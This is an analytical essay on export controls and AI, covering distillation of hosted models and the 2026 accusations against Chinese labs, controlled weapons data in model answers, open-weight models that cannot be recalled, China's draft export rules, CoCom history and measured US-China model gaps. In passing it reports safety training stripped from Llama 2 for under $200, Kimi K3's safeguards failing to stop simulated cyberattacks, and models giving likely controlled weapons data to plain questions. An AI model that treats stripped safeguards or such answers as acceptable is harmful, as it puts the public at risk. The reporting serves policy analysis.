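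US export controls could not keep strong encryption inside the country. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away an encryption program called PGP, and copies were soon in use abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case. Supporters later printed the program's source code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into computers. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

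In January 2000, after American companies had complained about lost sales and a federal appeals panel had ruled that source code was protected speech, the Clinton administration let companies export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a one-off review. A National Research Council committee had judged in 1996 that the controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption, and it recommended relaxing them but not ending them. The controls also did lasting damage at home. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites, including some run by the American government, into using the old export-grade keys.

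Part of this lesson applies to AI weights. A weights file is as easy to copy as PGP was, and just as hard for a government to get back. But thousands of programmers could write strong encryption themselves from a published description, whereas only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given date. Rivals that cannot get the weights have to repeat most of that work, so keeping the weights secret can delay them. That advantage disappears if the owner publishes the weights, or if a foreign company publishes an equally good model.

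### How distillation works

Even when the weights stay secret, a rival can use distillation to train its own model, called the student, on the answers of a hosted model, called the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google gave the method its name in 2015. Their student learned from the probability that the teacher gave to every possible answer. If the teacher gives one answer 70 percent, a second 25 percent and a third 5 percent, the student also learns that the second answer was more plausible than the third. A customer of a hosted model normally sees only the final answer, without these probabilities, so the student learns less from each answer.

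Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In 2025 DeepSeek trained a mid-sized model on 800,000 examples, most produced with its much larger R1. The mid-sized model then scored about 73 percent on an American mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead. Distillation can therefore transfer a good deal of reasoning ability cheaply, at least to a model that already has sound general abilities.

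Distillation does not give the student model the teacher's full training. In 2023 researchers at Berkeley trained weaker models on ChatGPT's answers, and human judges were impressed at first. More careful tests showed that the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's confident style and were little better at tasks the examples did not cover. The answers also don't show the student's owner how the teacher's developer chose its data or kept thousands of chips working together. And the owner has to wait until the teacher is available to use. The owner could still overtake the teacher by training the student further by other means, but would need its own skill and chips to do so.

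### The accusations of 2026

American companies have for years suspected Chinese ones of distilling their models. In 2024, according to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. In February 2026 OpenAI accused DeepSeek and others of distillation in a memo to a House committee, quoted in Mahmood's testimony. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

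The reported numbers then grew quickly. In June Anthropic told American lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, Lawfare reported. In September it accused seven Chinese laboratories and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to ThePrint. The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they cannot be added together.

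The US government largely backed the companies. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory. MeriTalk reported that the agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who studies Chinese AI, had told a Senate committee in April that there was "strong evidence" of the practice.

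On 30 September OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and attributed a core group of them to people linked to Moonshot. In October The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their newest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that The Information's report rests on anonymous sources and that nobody has published server logs or training data to support it.

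Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Their article quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, which relays a Reuters investigation, says Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation was an ordinary technique and that they would act on proven theft. By September, China was warning of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

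Some distillation almost certainly took place. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents, and several described it openly. In one 2024 study, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into training material for an Alibaba model. How much the large campaigns helped is much less certain. Anthropic can count the questions it receives, but it cannot see what anyone did with the answers. It would also benefit commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors.

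If each of the 151 million exchanges had produced 1,000 tokens, Alibaba would have collected 151 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about a hundred times as many, 14.8 trillion. Alibaba's collection would therefore be too small to replace the main part of a model's training, though DeepSeek's own experiment suggests that a small number of good examples can matter a great deal at the end of training. Chinese industry sources told Reuters that better algorithms and model designs had also helped them catch up, which is consistent with their published work.

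The American companies can make distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards cut data extraction by 90 to 99 percent. The same reports say that the Chinese laboratories then turned to OpenAI, whose defences were looser. If so, Anthropic's controls did little for the United States as a whole, because a comparable model was easier to reach elsewhere.

### Controlled information in a model's answers

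Copying a model may be unnecessary if its outputs explain how to build a weapon. American law controls technical data based on its content, regardless of who or what produced it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports a test by the Law Reform Institute and a specialist in the arms rules. The testers put plain questions to models from four leading American developers, without trying to get around any safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category of weapon.

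The test was small, and the institute has not disclosed the categories. Nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right. A wrong answer about a guidance unit is no use to a foreign factory, and even a correct one may leave out what an engineer knows from practice. But a user can describe a failure to an AI model and ask what to try next, which nobody can do with a stolen manual. Like the unsuccessful helpers in Collins's laser study, the model has never built the device, though it may have been trained on accounts by many people who did.

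The developer would probably count as the exporter, because it decides who may use the model. Civil liability does not depend on intent, so the developer could be liable even if a user tricked the model. The exemption for public information does not always protect the developer, since a model can combine scattered public facts into something nobody has published. The developer also cannot reliably tell whether a user is a Canadian in Canada, who may need no licence, or a Russian in Russia, who is barred from receiving the information. A specialist can take hours to classify a single document.

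Blocking every answer that touches on aerospace or advanced manufacturing would make the models much less useful, and foreign users could ask a Chinese model instead. The article therefore recommends that the government focus on the most sensitive subjects, which seems sensible. When the article appeared, neither the State Department nor the Commerce Department had issued authoritative guidance.

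### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Unlike a hosted model, an open-weight model runs on the computers of whoever downloaded it, and the developer often does not know who they are. The developer can take down the official download page but cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded.

In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum, and Meta's takedown requests did not stop the copying. Licence terms are not much more effective. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at a military academy, had adapted a later Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company could do little except say that it had not authorised the researchers' use.

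The developer also loses the option, which Anthropic used with Fable 5, of adding safeguards later. Anyone who has downloaded the model can decline the update and remove the protections it came with. In 2023, researchers undid most of the safety training in a large Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing.

The clearest recent case is Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in July 2026. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, British and American government testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, though the best closed models did so more often. If someone later finds a way to make Kimi K3 more dangerous, Moonshot will not be able to withdraw it.

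The cost of running such a model provides some protection. Kimi K3's weights consist of 2.8 trillion numbers, called parameters. Stored at four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes and fit on an ordinary hard disk. But running the model at a useful speed requires at least 18 Nvidia H100 chips just to hold the weights in memory. Most hobbyists cannot afford that, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could buy or rent the chips.

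### China's Announcement No. 48

China has gained influence by giving its models away, and it is now preparing to control some of them. On 16 October 2026, in Announcement No. 48, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six AI technologies whose export the draft would prohibit and 17 that would need an export licence. The prohibition would cover certain AI tools that write malicious code to attack critical systems, while AI tools that find software flaws would need a licence if they performed well enough.

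The most important entry covers the core technology of large models. A model falls under it if it meets any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or amount of use.

A company would need a licence to export the weights of such a model. According to ChinaTalk (2026), it would also need one for know-how that even open-weight developers often keep private, such as the source code and methods for making training more efficient. A separate entry covers methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Linwei Ding's company advertised experience of this kind. The draft covers more of the know-how behind a model than the American control on weights did, and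 the United States deleted that control a month later.

No Chinese model currently meets the first test. ChinaTalk, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, met the second test of 2 trillion parameters in October. A company could choose to keep its models just below that size, but Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The top-ten test is the vaguest, because the draft does not specify whose rankings count.

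The draft answers a question American law left open in June. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said that a company would not be exporting a restricted model's technology by letting foreigners use the model through an app or over a network. Installing the model on computers abroad would be an export, although the company might get an automatic licence if it owned those computers.

The controls would treat open-source releases leniently. They would not cover technology already in the public domain, or Kimi K3's weights once Moonshot had published them. A company publishing a new model above the thresholds could use automatic licensing, which according to the Global Times would let exports proceed once the company registered. Officials would know about each release in advance and could make the licence less automatic if a model worried them. Once a model was published, though, the control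 on its weights would seem to do almost nothing, since anyone could download them. ChinaTalk thinks companies have an incentive to publish large models before the final rules arrive.

One part of the announcement took effect at once, on 16 October. Companies must now register with the ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and this includes exports already under way. The requirement applies when a company sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. The company must name the recipient, the country, the purpose and the expected value. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registration is not a licence. Companies have to judge for themselves whether they are covered. The form also asks about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases.

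The rule on foreign control follows the case of Manus, a Chinese AI company that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but Beijing had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the new system, a similar sale would need an export licence if the technology were on the restricted list.

The public comment period ended on 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have adopted the draft since then, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called it a proposal on 3 December. Until they adopt it, a Chinese company sending a large model's weights abroad has to register the export but does not need a licence under the new entries.

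## How much time controls have bought in the past

How much delay a control adds depends on what else the rival lacks. Stolen drawings, for example, are not much use to a country that does not yet have the uranium it needs.

### A model of inputs and routes

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a rival wants to build a guidance unit and needs know-how, production equipment and materials. It works on all of these inputs at once, takes the fastest open route to each, and can build the unit when the last input arrives. The time it needs is

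T = max over inputs of (min over routes of the time needed).

The rival would need 60 months to develop the know-how without outside help, or 24 if it hires people who have it. It would need 96 months to develop the equipment without outside help, or 36 if it smuggles the equipment in. It can buy the materials openly in 12 months.

| What the leader blocks | Know-how | Equipment | Time needed (T) | Delay added |
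|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 months | 36 months | 36 months | none |
| Hiring only | 60 months | 36 months | 60 months | 24 months |
| Smuggling only | 24 months | 96 months | 96 months | 60 months |
| Hiring and smuggling | 60 months | 96 months | 96 months | 60 months |

A control adds delay only if it further slows the slowest input or makes another input the slowest. Once the leader has stopped the smuggling, stopping the hiring adds no delay, because the rival will have the know-how three years before the equipment. Slowing the hiring from 24 months to 35 would also add no delay, even with the smuggling route open.

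The hiring control may still be worth having as insurance. If the leader has an even chance of stopping the smuggling, the rival needs 66 months on average when it can hire freely and 78 when it cannot. The 12-month difference comes entirely from the cases in which the smuggling succeeds.

Blocking one route also achieves nothing if the rival has another that is equally fast. In 1983 an American company applied to sell a $450,000 magnetic resonance spectrometer, a laboratory instrument, to a medical research institute in Eastern Europe. Officials took 910 days to approve the sale, according to the National Academies' 1987 report *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*. In the meantime a German competitor sold several similar systems to Soviet-bloc customers. The centrifuge programmes Kemp studied are a more extreme example, since a small team could apparently supply the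 input that took longest to obtain.

The model assumes that the rival can work on everything at once, which is often false. If the engineers must learn the process before they can choose the equipment, the rival needs 24 plus 36 months, or 60 in total. Blocking the hiring then delays the rival by 36 months, whether or not the smuggling succeeds.

The model also treats the time the rival needs to develop the capability alone as fixed, although a government that cannot buy something may spend much more on making it. Lewis, in *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures*, argues that American limits on fast computers and chips in the 1990s gave China more reason to build its own chip industry. Buyers could also get around the limits by combining several slower, uncontrolled chips.

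### What American officials found out about CoCom

CoCom operated from 1949 to 1994, mainly against the Soviet Union, and American officials and scholars assessed it several times. One of the broadest studies, the congressional Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), reported that most observers of export licensing thought Western technology had helped the Soviet military but disagreed on how much. One reason was that the U.S. government had never specified which military advantages the controls were meant to preserve.

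OTA also found that a shortage of hard currency, money Western sellers would accept, held back trade with Communist countries more than export controls did. For many civilian purchases, the longest delay was therefore in getting the money. Controls mattered in a few industries that Moscow put first when spending its hard currency, such as computers and oil equipment.

Much better information arrived in the early 1980s, when a Soviet official code-named Farewell passed documents to French intelligence. The documents described how the Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet weapons development, collected requests for Western technology and assigned them to spies and trade officials. The US Office of the Secretary of Defense published many of the details in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), which the CIA also distributed.

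In the early 1980s the Commission issued more than 3,500 requests a year, and its collectors met about a third of them. The Pentagon took this as a strong sign that export controls and counterintelligence were having an effect. But nobody knows how many requests would have failed in a free market, and most unmet requests stayed on the list. If every request had a one-in-three chance each year, about 70 percent would succeed within three years. The number of successes was also rising, from about 3,500 in 1976–1980 to an expected 5,000 or more in 1981–1985.

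The Soviets estimated that Western technology shortened research by up to two years on well-advanced projects and by up to five on early-stage ones. Documents on the American F-18 fighter reportedly saved them five years in developing radars for their own fighters. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said in September 1985 that the Soviets were advancing their military programmes "by several years" (Los Angeles Times, 1985). But Western technology eliminated or shortened stages of research in only 27 percent of the roughly 5,000 projects that benefited each year. In most of the others, it improved the technical level of the work.

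The Pentagon also found that the Soviet Union took about as long as before to field an advanced weapon, because its designers used the time they saved to build something more ambitious. This still narrowed the Western lead, since the Soviet Union reached the higher capability sooner than it otherwise would have. But nobody can measure the effect of controls from delivery dates alone, because a control may make a weapon worse without delaying it.

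Much of this evidence concerns espionage, which bypasses export licensing. Soviet intelligence officers collected the F-18 documents, for example. Export controls were more relevant to a separate Soviet programme that bought production equipment in quantity, often through middlemen who disguised its destination. From the early 1970s to the early 1980s, the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 pieces of Western equipment for making microelectronics. The Pentagon concluded that protecting such products was as important as protecting the know-how behind them. Nine years earlier, the Bucy Report had advised approving most product sales quickly.

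### Conflicting estimates of the Soviet lag

American officials disagreed about how far the Soviet Union lagged in microelectronics. The Defense Department calculated from the Farewell documents that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for controls on China. But in 1986 the CIA put the Soviet lag in semiconductors at 8–9 years, according to *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, by the American diplomat Darrow Godeski Merton.

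In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export-control work, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Defense Department's later estimate was so different that, if both meant the same lead, one was badly wrong. They may have been measuring different things, because a country can make a few good chips in a laboratory years before it can make millions in a factory. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* forecast no Soviet supercomputer before 1985, at least nine years after the first American commercial one.

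The CIA judged that controls were only "possibly" a factor in the semiconductor gap, and put more blame on poor Soviet production and management. It also thought that imported technology had narrowed the gap. These judgements could both be right, because the Soviet Union got so much equipment despite the controls that the controls could have had little effect even if the equipment was valuable.

A long lag in computers also did not necessarily delay Soviet weapons by the same amount. The CIA noted that Soviet designers generally avoided complex weapons that depended on advanced computers, and so had probably not strained the country's computing ability. Computers were not the slowest input for the weapons they did build, so controls on computers would have added little delay. The CIA expected this to change as the Soviet Union tried to keep up with newer Western weapons.

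A National Academies panel with access to classified briefings concluded in 1987 that controls made Western technology harder and more expensive for the Soviet Union to get but rarely cut off access completely. The panel called its evidence limited. Intelligence sources estimated that the Soviets paid at least twice the market price for what they bought illegally. Yet about 70 percent of the Western items they sought and obtained were under some form of national security export control. That share was the same in 1981–85 as in the previous five years, when Western controls were looser.

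The panel still supported export controls, though the National Academies conceded that these could be "neither perfect nor permanent". The panel mainly complained that officials spread their effort too thinly. About 90 percent of licence applications were for exports to non-Communist countries, and officials took about as long over unimportant items as over important ones. An American customs officer abroad told the panel that he and his colleagues spent most of their time "chasing after PCs".

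### Whether Soviet industry was to blame

Richard Perle, who took over the Pentagon's part of the export-control system in 1981, defended its record in the foreword to Cropsey's *Safeguarding Defense Technology, Enabling Commerce* (2001). He recalled an intelligence document that listed more than 5,000 Soviet military programmes dependent on Western technology. One was the SS-20, a nuclear missile aimed at Western Europe, which he said relied on the West for everything from its engine technology to the presses that formed its body. He admitted to "excessive zeal on occasion" but thought history had shown the Pentagon was right to try.

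Perle's evidence shows that the Soviets wanted Western technology, but not how long the controls delayed them. The SS-20 had been in service for about five years when he saw the document. He also cited Russian defence officials who had told him how important American technology had been. The officials were then looking for partners to help market their aircraft, so they had a reason to tell an influential American what he wanted to hear.

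Philip Hanson, an economist who studied Soviet imports of Western technology, concluded that CoCom was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. His support for the controls is more credible because he had no record of his own to justify. A possible reason for their effect is that, as the Pentagon found, Soviet scientists were good at basic research but Soviet industry struggled to turn designs into products it could make in large numbers. Production equipment was therefore plausibly the main bottleneck, and much of what CoCom controlled was production equipment.

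Most of the evidence for the other side comes from Soviet factories that did get Western technology. Merton recounts that Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, but a 1975 survey found that many were unused and that 85 percent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand on tracing paper. At one chemical plant, managers made British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three anticlockwise turns.

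The historian Chris Miller argues that copying itself kept the Soviet Union behind, because by the time its engineers had reproduced a Western production line, Western companies had moved on to the next one. Soviet engineers had copied an Intel microprocessor so closely that they kept most of its part number, but the Pentagon expected the problem to get worse because newer chips had far more connections to trace and were harder to manufacture.

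The two explanations are compatible. A factory cannot start learning to use a machine until the machine arrives. If controls delay delivery by a year and the factory then needs five years to get the machine working properly, the factory causes most of the wait, but the controls have still added a year. Controls add no delay only if the factory would not have been ready for the machine any earlier. That was plainly true of the unused photocopiers, but probably less true of a missile plant with first claim on the country's engineers.

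Soviet failings probably account for most of the gap, though controls probably added some delay in the military industries best able to use the technology they denied. Seth Cropsey claimed that export controls helped to shorten the Cold War. For that to be true, the delay would have to have been large enough to affect Soviet policy, and neither the CIA nor the Academies' panel established that it was.

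### What CoCom-era controls cost the West

A 1985 Pentagon study was the most detailed official attempt to put a value on the controls. Its experts picked out 79 militarily important cases from about 2,000 applications to export directly to the Soviet bloc, most of them refused by the government. They estimated that approving these exports would have saved the Soviet Union $500 million to $1 billion a year over 13 years, and that Western countries would have had to spend about the same amount on countermeasures.

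The Academies' panel gave the estimate little weight. The Pentagon had counted every refusal as a successful denial, without checking whether the Soviets got the same technology by another route or could have used it. The panel asked for the data behind the figures but never received it.

The panel also commissioned an estimate of the costs, which came to about $9.3 billion for 1985 and nearly 200,000 American jobs. The largest item was $5.9 billion in lost sales to other Western countries, compared with only $1.4 billion in lost sales to the East. The estimate compared the actual system with one in which all CoCom members applied the same rules, so it mostly measured the cost to the United States of being stricter than its allies.

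The $9.3 billion cost estimate is not directly comparable with the Pentagon's $1 billion estimate of the benefits. The Pentagon counted only a small set of refused exports and left out sales that companies never proposed because they expected a refusal. The cost estimate consists mostly of lost sales, which exceed the loss to the economy because some of the workers and materials would have been used to make other products. The panel itself thought a purely numerical comparison was impossible.

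The cost estimate also included about $500 million a year in research that American companies did not carry out because they had less revenue. Losing that research hurts the companies and also slows the country in the lead. A survey for the panel suggests that this problem could grow, since 38 percent of the 170 companies had customers who said they would prefer a supplier outside the United States to avoid American controls. Foreign satellite makers later appealed to that preference in their marketing.

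### Moving satellites to the munitions list

In the 1990s American companies launched some of their communications satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. After launches failed in 1995 and 1996, engineers from the satellite makers Hughes and Loral helped investigate the causes. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that their advice could also make Chinese missiles more reliable. Congress responded by moving commercial communications satellites from the dual-use rules to ITAR, the rules for weapons, from March 1999.

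The new rule was a response to engineers advising China, but it covered satellites and their parts whoever the buyer was. An American manufacturer now needed the State Department's approval to discuss a satellite's technical details with a British operator or a French insurer. Foreign buyers could not be sure when they would get their satellites or whether they could launch them on Chinese rockets.

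The European manufacturer Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, designed satellites without American parts that needed ITAR approval and marketed them as "ITAR-free". In 2005 one of them became the first Western-built communications satellite in about six years to fly on a Chinese rocket. The label was partly wrong. In 2013 the American company Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million over unlicensed exports of electronic parts that the State Department considered subject to ITAR, and Thales Alenia Space gave up the ITAR-free line.

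According to Merton, the American share of the world market for commercial satellites fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005, and the rule inadvertently strengthened European competitors. Critics have often cited the fall as proof that the rule did damage, and foreign competitors advertised that the rule did not apply to them. In a 2007 government survey, American space companies blamed export controls for roughly $600 million a year in lost foreign sales.

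The market figures alone are weak evidence, however. The comparison starts in 1995, four years before the rule took effect. In 1995 the State Department still licensed the more advanced commercial satellites, the last of which moved to the Commerce Department in 1996. American companies therefore won 73 percent of the market under part of the same system that people later blamed for their decline.

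Other things changed between 1995 and 2005. Investors lost heavily on American satellite-telephone networks at the end of the 1990s, and orders fell when the telecommunications boom collapsed. The euro was weak for several years, which made European satellites cheaper. Boeing, which bought Hughes's satellite business in 2000, had trouble with the solar panels on its largest model. Operators typically order only a couple of dozen large communications satellites a year, so a few lost contracts can change the shares considerably. American companies probably lost a significant number of sales because of the rule, particularly to customers who wanted a Chinese launch, but it is unlikely to explain most of a 48-point fall.

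In January 2013 Congress allowed the president to reverse the move, and in 2014 the government returned most commercial satellites to the dual-use rules but kept the ban on exporting them to China. The American share has since recovered to about 50 percent, but Merton attributes this mainly to policies that encouraged commercial space ventures. The recovery is therefore no better evidence of the rule's harm than the fall was.

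The benefit is at least as uncertain. The rule deprived China's rocket builders of Western customers for about six years, a real delay in one line of business. They lost no rockets in that time, so they evidently no longer needed American help to launch reliably. They may already have learned what they needed from the investigations of the 1990s. In 2007 China launched a communications satellite it had built for Nigeria, although the satellite failed the following year. Nobody can say whether China would have reached that point sooner if American companies had been free to sell it parts.

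### The missing comparison

Nobody could observe how far behind the Soviet Union would have been without CoCom. If its semiconductor industry was eight and a half years behind in 1986, the controls might have added a year and a half to a seven-year lag that would have existed under free trade, or four and a half years to a four-year lag. Everything the CIA could see in 1986 would look the same in both cases.

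Economists often get around this problem by comparing a country before and after a policy starts. They can estimate the effect of a trade sanction more confidently because it has a clear starting date and sometimes an end. The Academies' panel explained that the method seldom works for national security controls because they had run continuously since the late 1940s. Controls on the Soviet Union loosened in the 1970s and tightened in the 1980s, but the Soviet economy was also slowing, and Moscow was spending more on spying.

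According to the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, a 1983 intelligence estimate, the Soviet Union usually needed another five to 12 years to deploy a weapon in development. Much of the effect of the stricter controls of the early 1980s would therefore have appeared in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

A second Soviet bomb design helps historians estimate how much time Fuchs saved the Soviet Union. CoCom's effect is harder to estimate because the closest comparison is with civilian industries that could legally import Western technology. OTA found that most industries with substantial imports were still about as far behind the West as they had been 15 years earlier. This suggests that Soviet semiconductors would also have lagged well behind if the West had sold equipment freely. But the Soviet military had better engineers and more money than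 chemical plants did, so it might have made better use of Western equipment.

The Soviet Union lobbied hard against the controls, which Merton considers the best indirect evidence that they worked. The lobbying does suggest that the controls burdened Moscow, but it doesn't show that they caused delays, because a government paying double for smuggled machines would lobby to bring the price down even if every machine arrived on time.

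The people with the best information also had reasons to distort it. The Pentagon said that Soviet managers generally inflated savings to make their own role look more important, although it thought their figures for Western technology were conservative. The Pentagon itself wanted stricter controls, and the companies that reported lost sales wanted looser ones.

Governments could judge future controls better by recording, before each one starts, when they would expect the rival to succeed if there were no control and which input they expect to be the slowest. These forecasts would often be wrong, but the control's defenders and critics could not change them later to suit the result.

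## How long the lead in AI lasts under controls

The CIA had to estimate the Soviet lag in semiconductors from intelligence reports. China's lag in AI is easier to measure because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, and anyone can test them against American models. A tester typically finds an older American model that performs about as well as a new Chinese one, then counts the months between their releases. By that method, the best Chinese models of 2026 have mostly been four to eight months behind.

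### The measured gaps

The research group Epoch AI lists its estimates in *Open-weight models*. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and followed it with an *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai is a Beijing company also known as Zhipu. Britain's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking, in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

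| Tester | Models tested | Basis of comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January–May 2026 | Index of many tests | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests in five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Tests in four fields | 6 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking tasks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking tests | 6–7 months |

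Epoch AI estimated in May that the best open-weight models were four months, or 8 index points, behind the best closed ones. It compared the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The four-month and 8-point figures can both be right because models improve in jumps. If a new closed model raises the record from 150 to 158 and an open model reaches 151 four months later, the open model is four months behind by date and 7 points behind in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows the same pattern. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a different index, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, but the best closed model by then scored 60.

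CAISI uses a method from school testing, treating each model as a student and each task as an exam question. It assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and reports ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. The model closest to V4 Pro's level was GPT-5, which was eight months old.

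The estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro both scored 96 percent on one mathematics competition, but on an unpublished programming test GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and V4 Pro 44 percent. CAISI calculated that the tests DeepSeek had picked for its own report put V4 Pro only about two months behind. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek itself acknowledged a longer lag of three to six months. CAISI committed to its own tests before seeing the results, which is a good reason to prefer the estimate based on them.

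*How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and suggests that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting for this would raise Epoch's estimate from four months to nearly eight, close to CAISI's. Private tests can overstate the gap, because their owners often rent open models from other companies, which may run them badly. CAISI avoided this by running DeepSeek's V4 Pro on servers it controlled and reproducing one of the company's own scores.

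The trend is less clear than the size of the gap. CAISI's chart shows the United States pulling away, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap, and suggests CAISI may have a political agenda. Epoch's average barely changed, going from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. British testers found the lag in hacking shrinking, from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026.

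That British range slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. The institute gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and a long simulated attack on a company's network. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven on the long one. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the simulated attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models at hacking.

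Later reports give conflicting evidence. In August Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In November the chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in areas such as cybersecurity. Their report cites an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. That gap is only slightly shorter than six months, and the developer competes with Z.ai.

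A week later Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at nine months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) had put the gap at about 3 percent in October and called it the lowest on record. Abiri had already reported a gap of 2 percent in 2025, so the two sources cannot be using the same measure. A percentage gap is also a poor measure of the lag in time, because two models can both score 96 percent on an easy test and be eight months apart on a hard one.

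These figures only approximate the gap between the United States and China, because they compare release dates and companies in both countries have unreleased models. Epoch's figures also compare open models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones, and Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how much a single figure can leave out. The two institutes tested Moonshot's model in July, shortly before the company published its weights. They could run only a few of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

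The first test used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model gets a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns partial credit for intermediate steps, such as crashing the program or reading and changing its memory. The final stage is running code of the attacker's choice, which lets the attacker take over the target.

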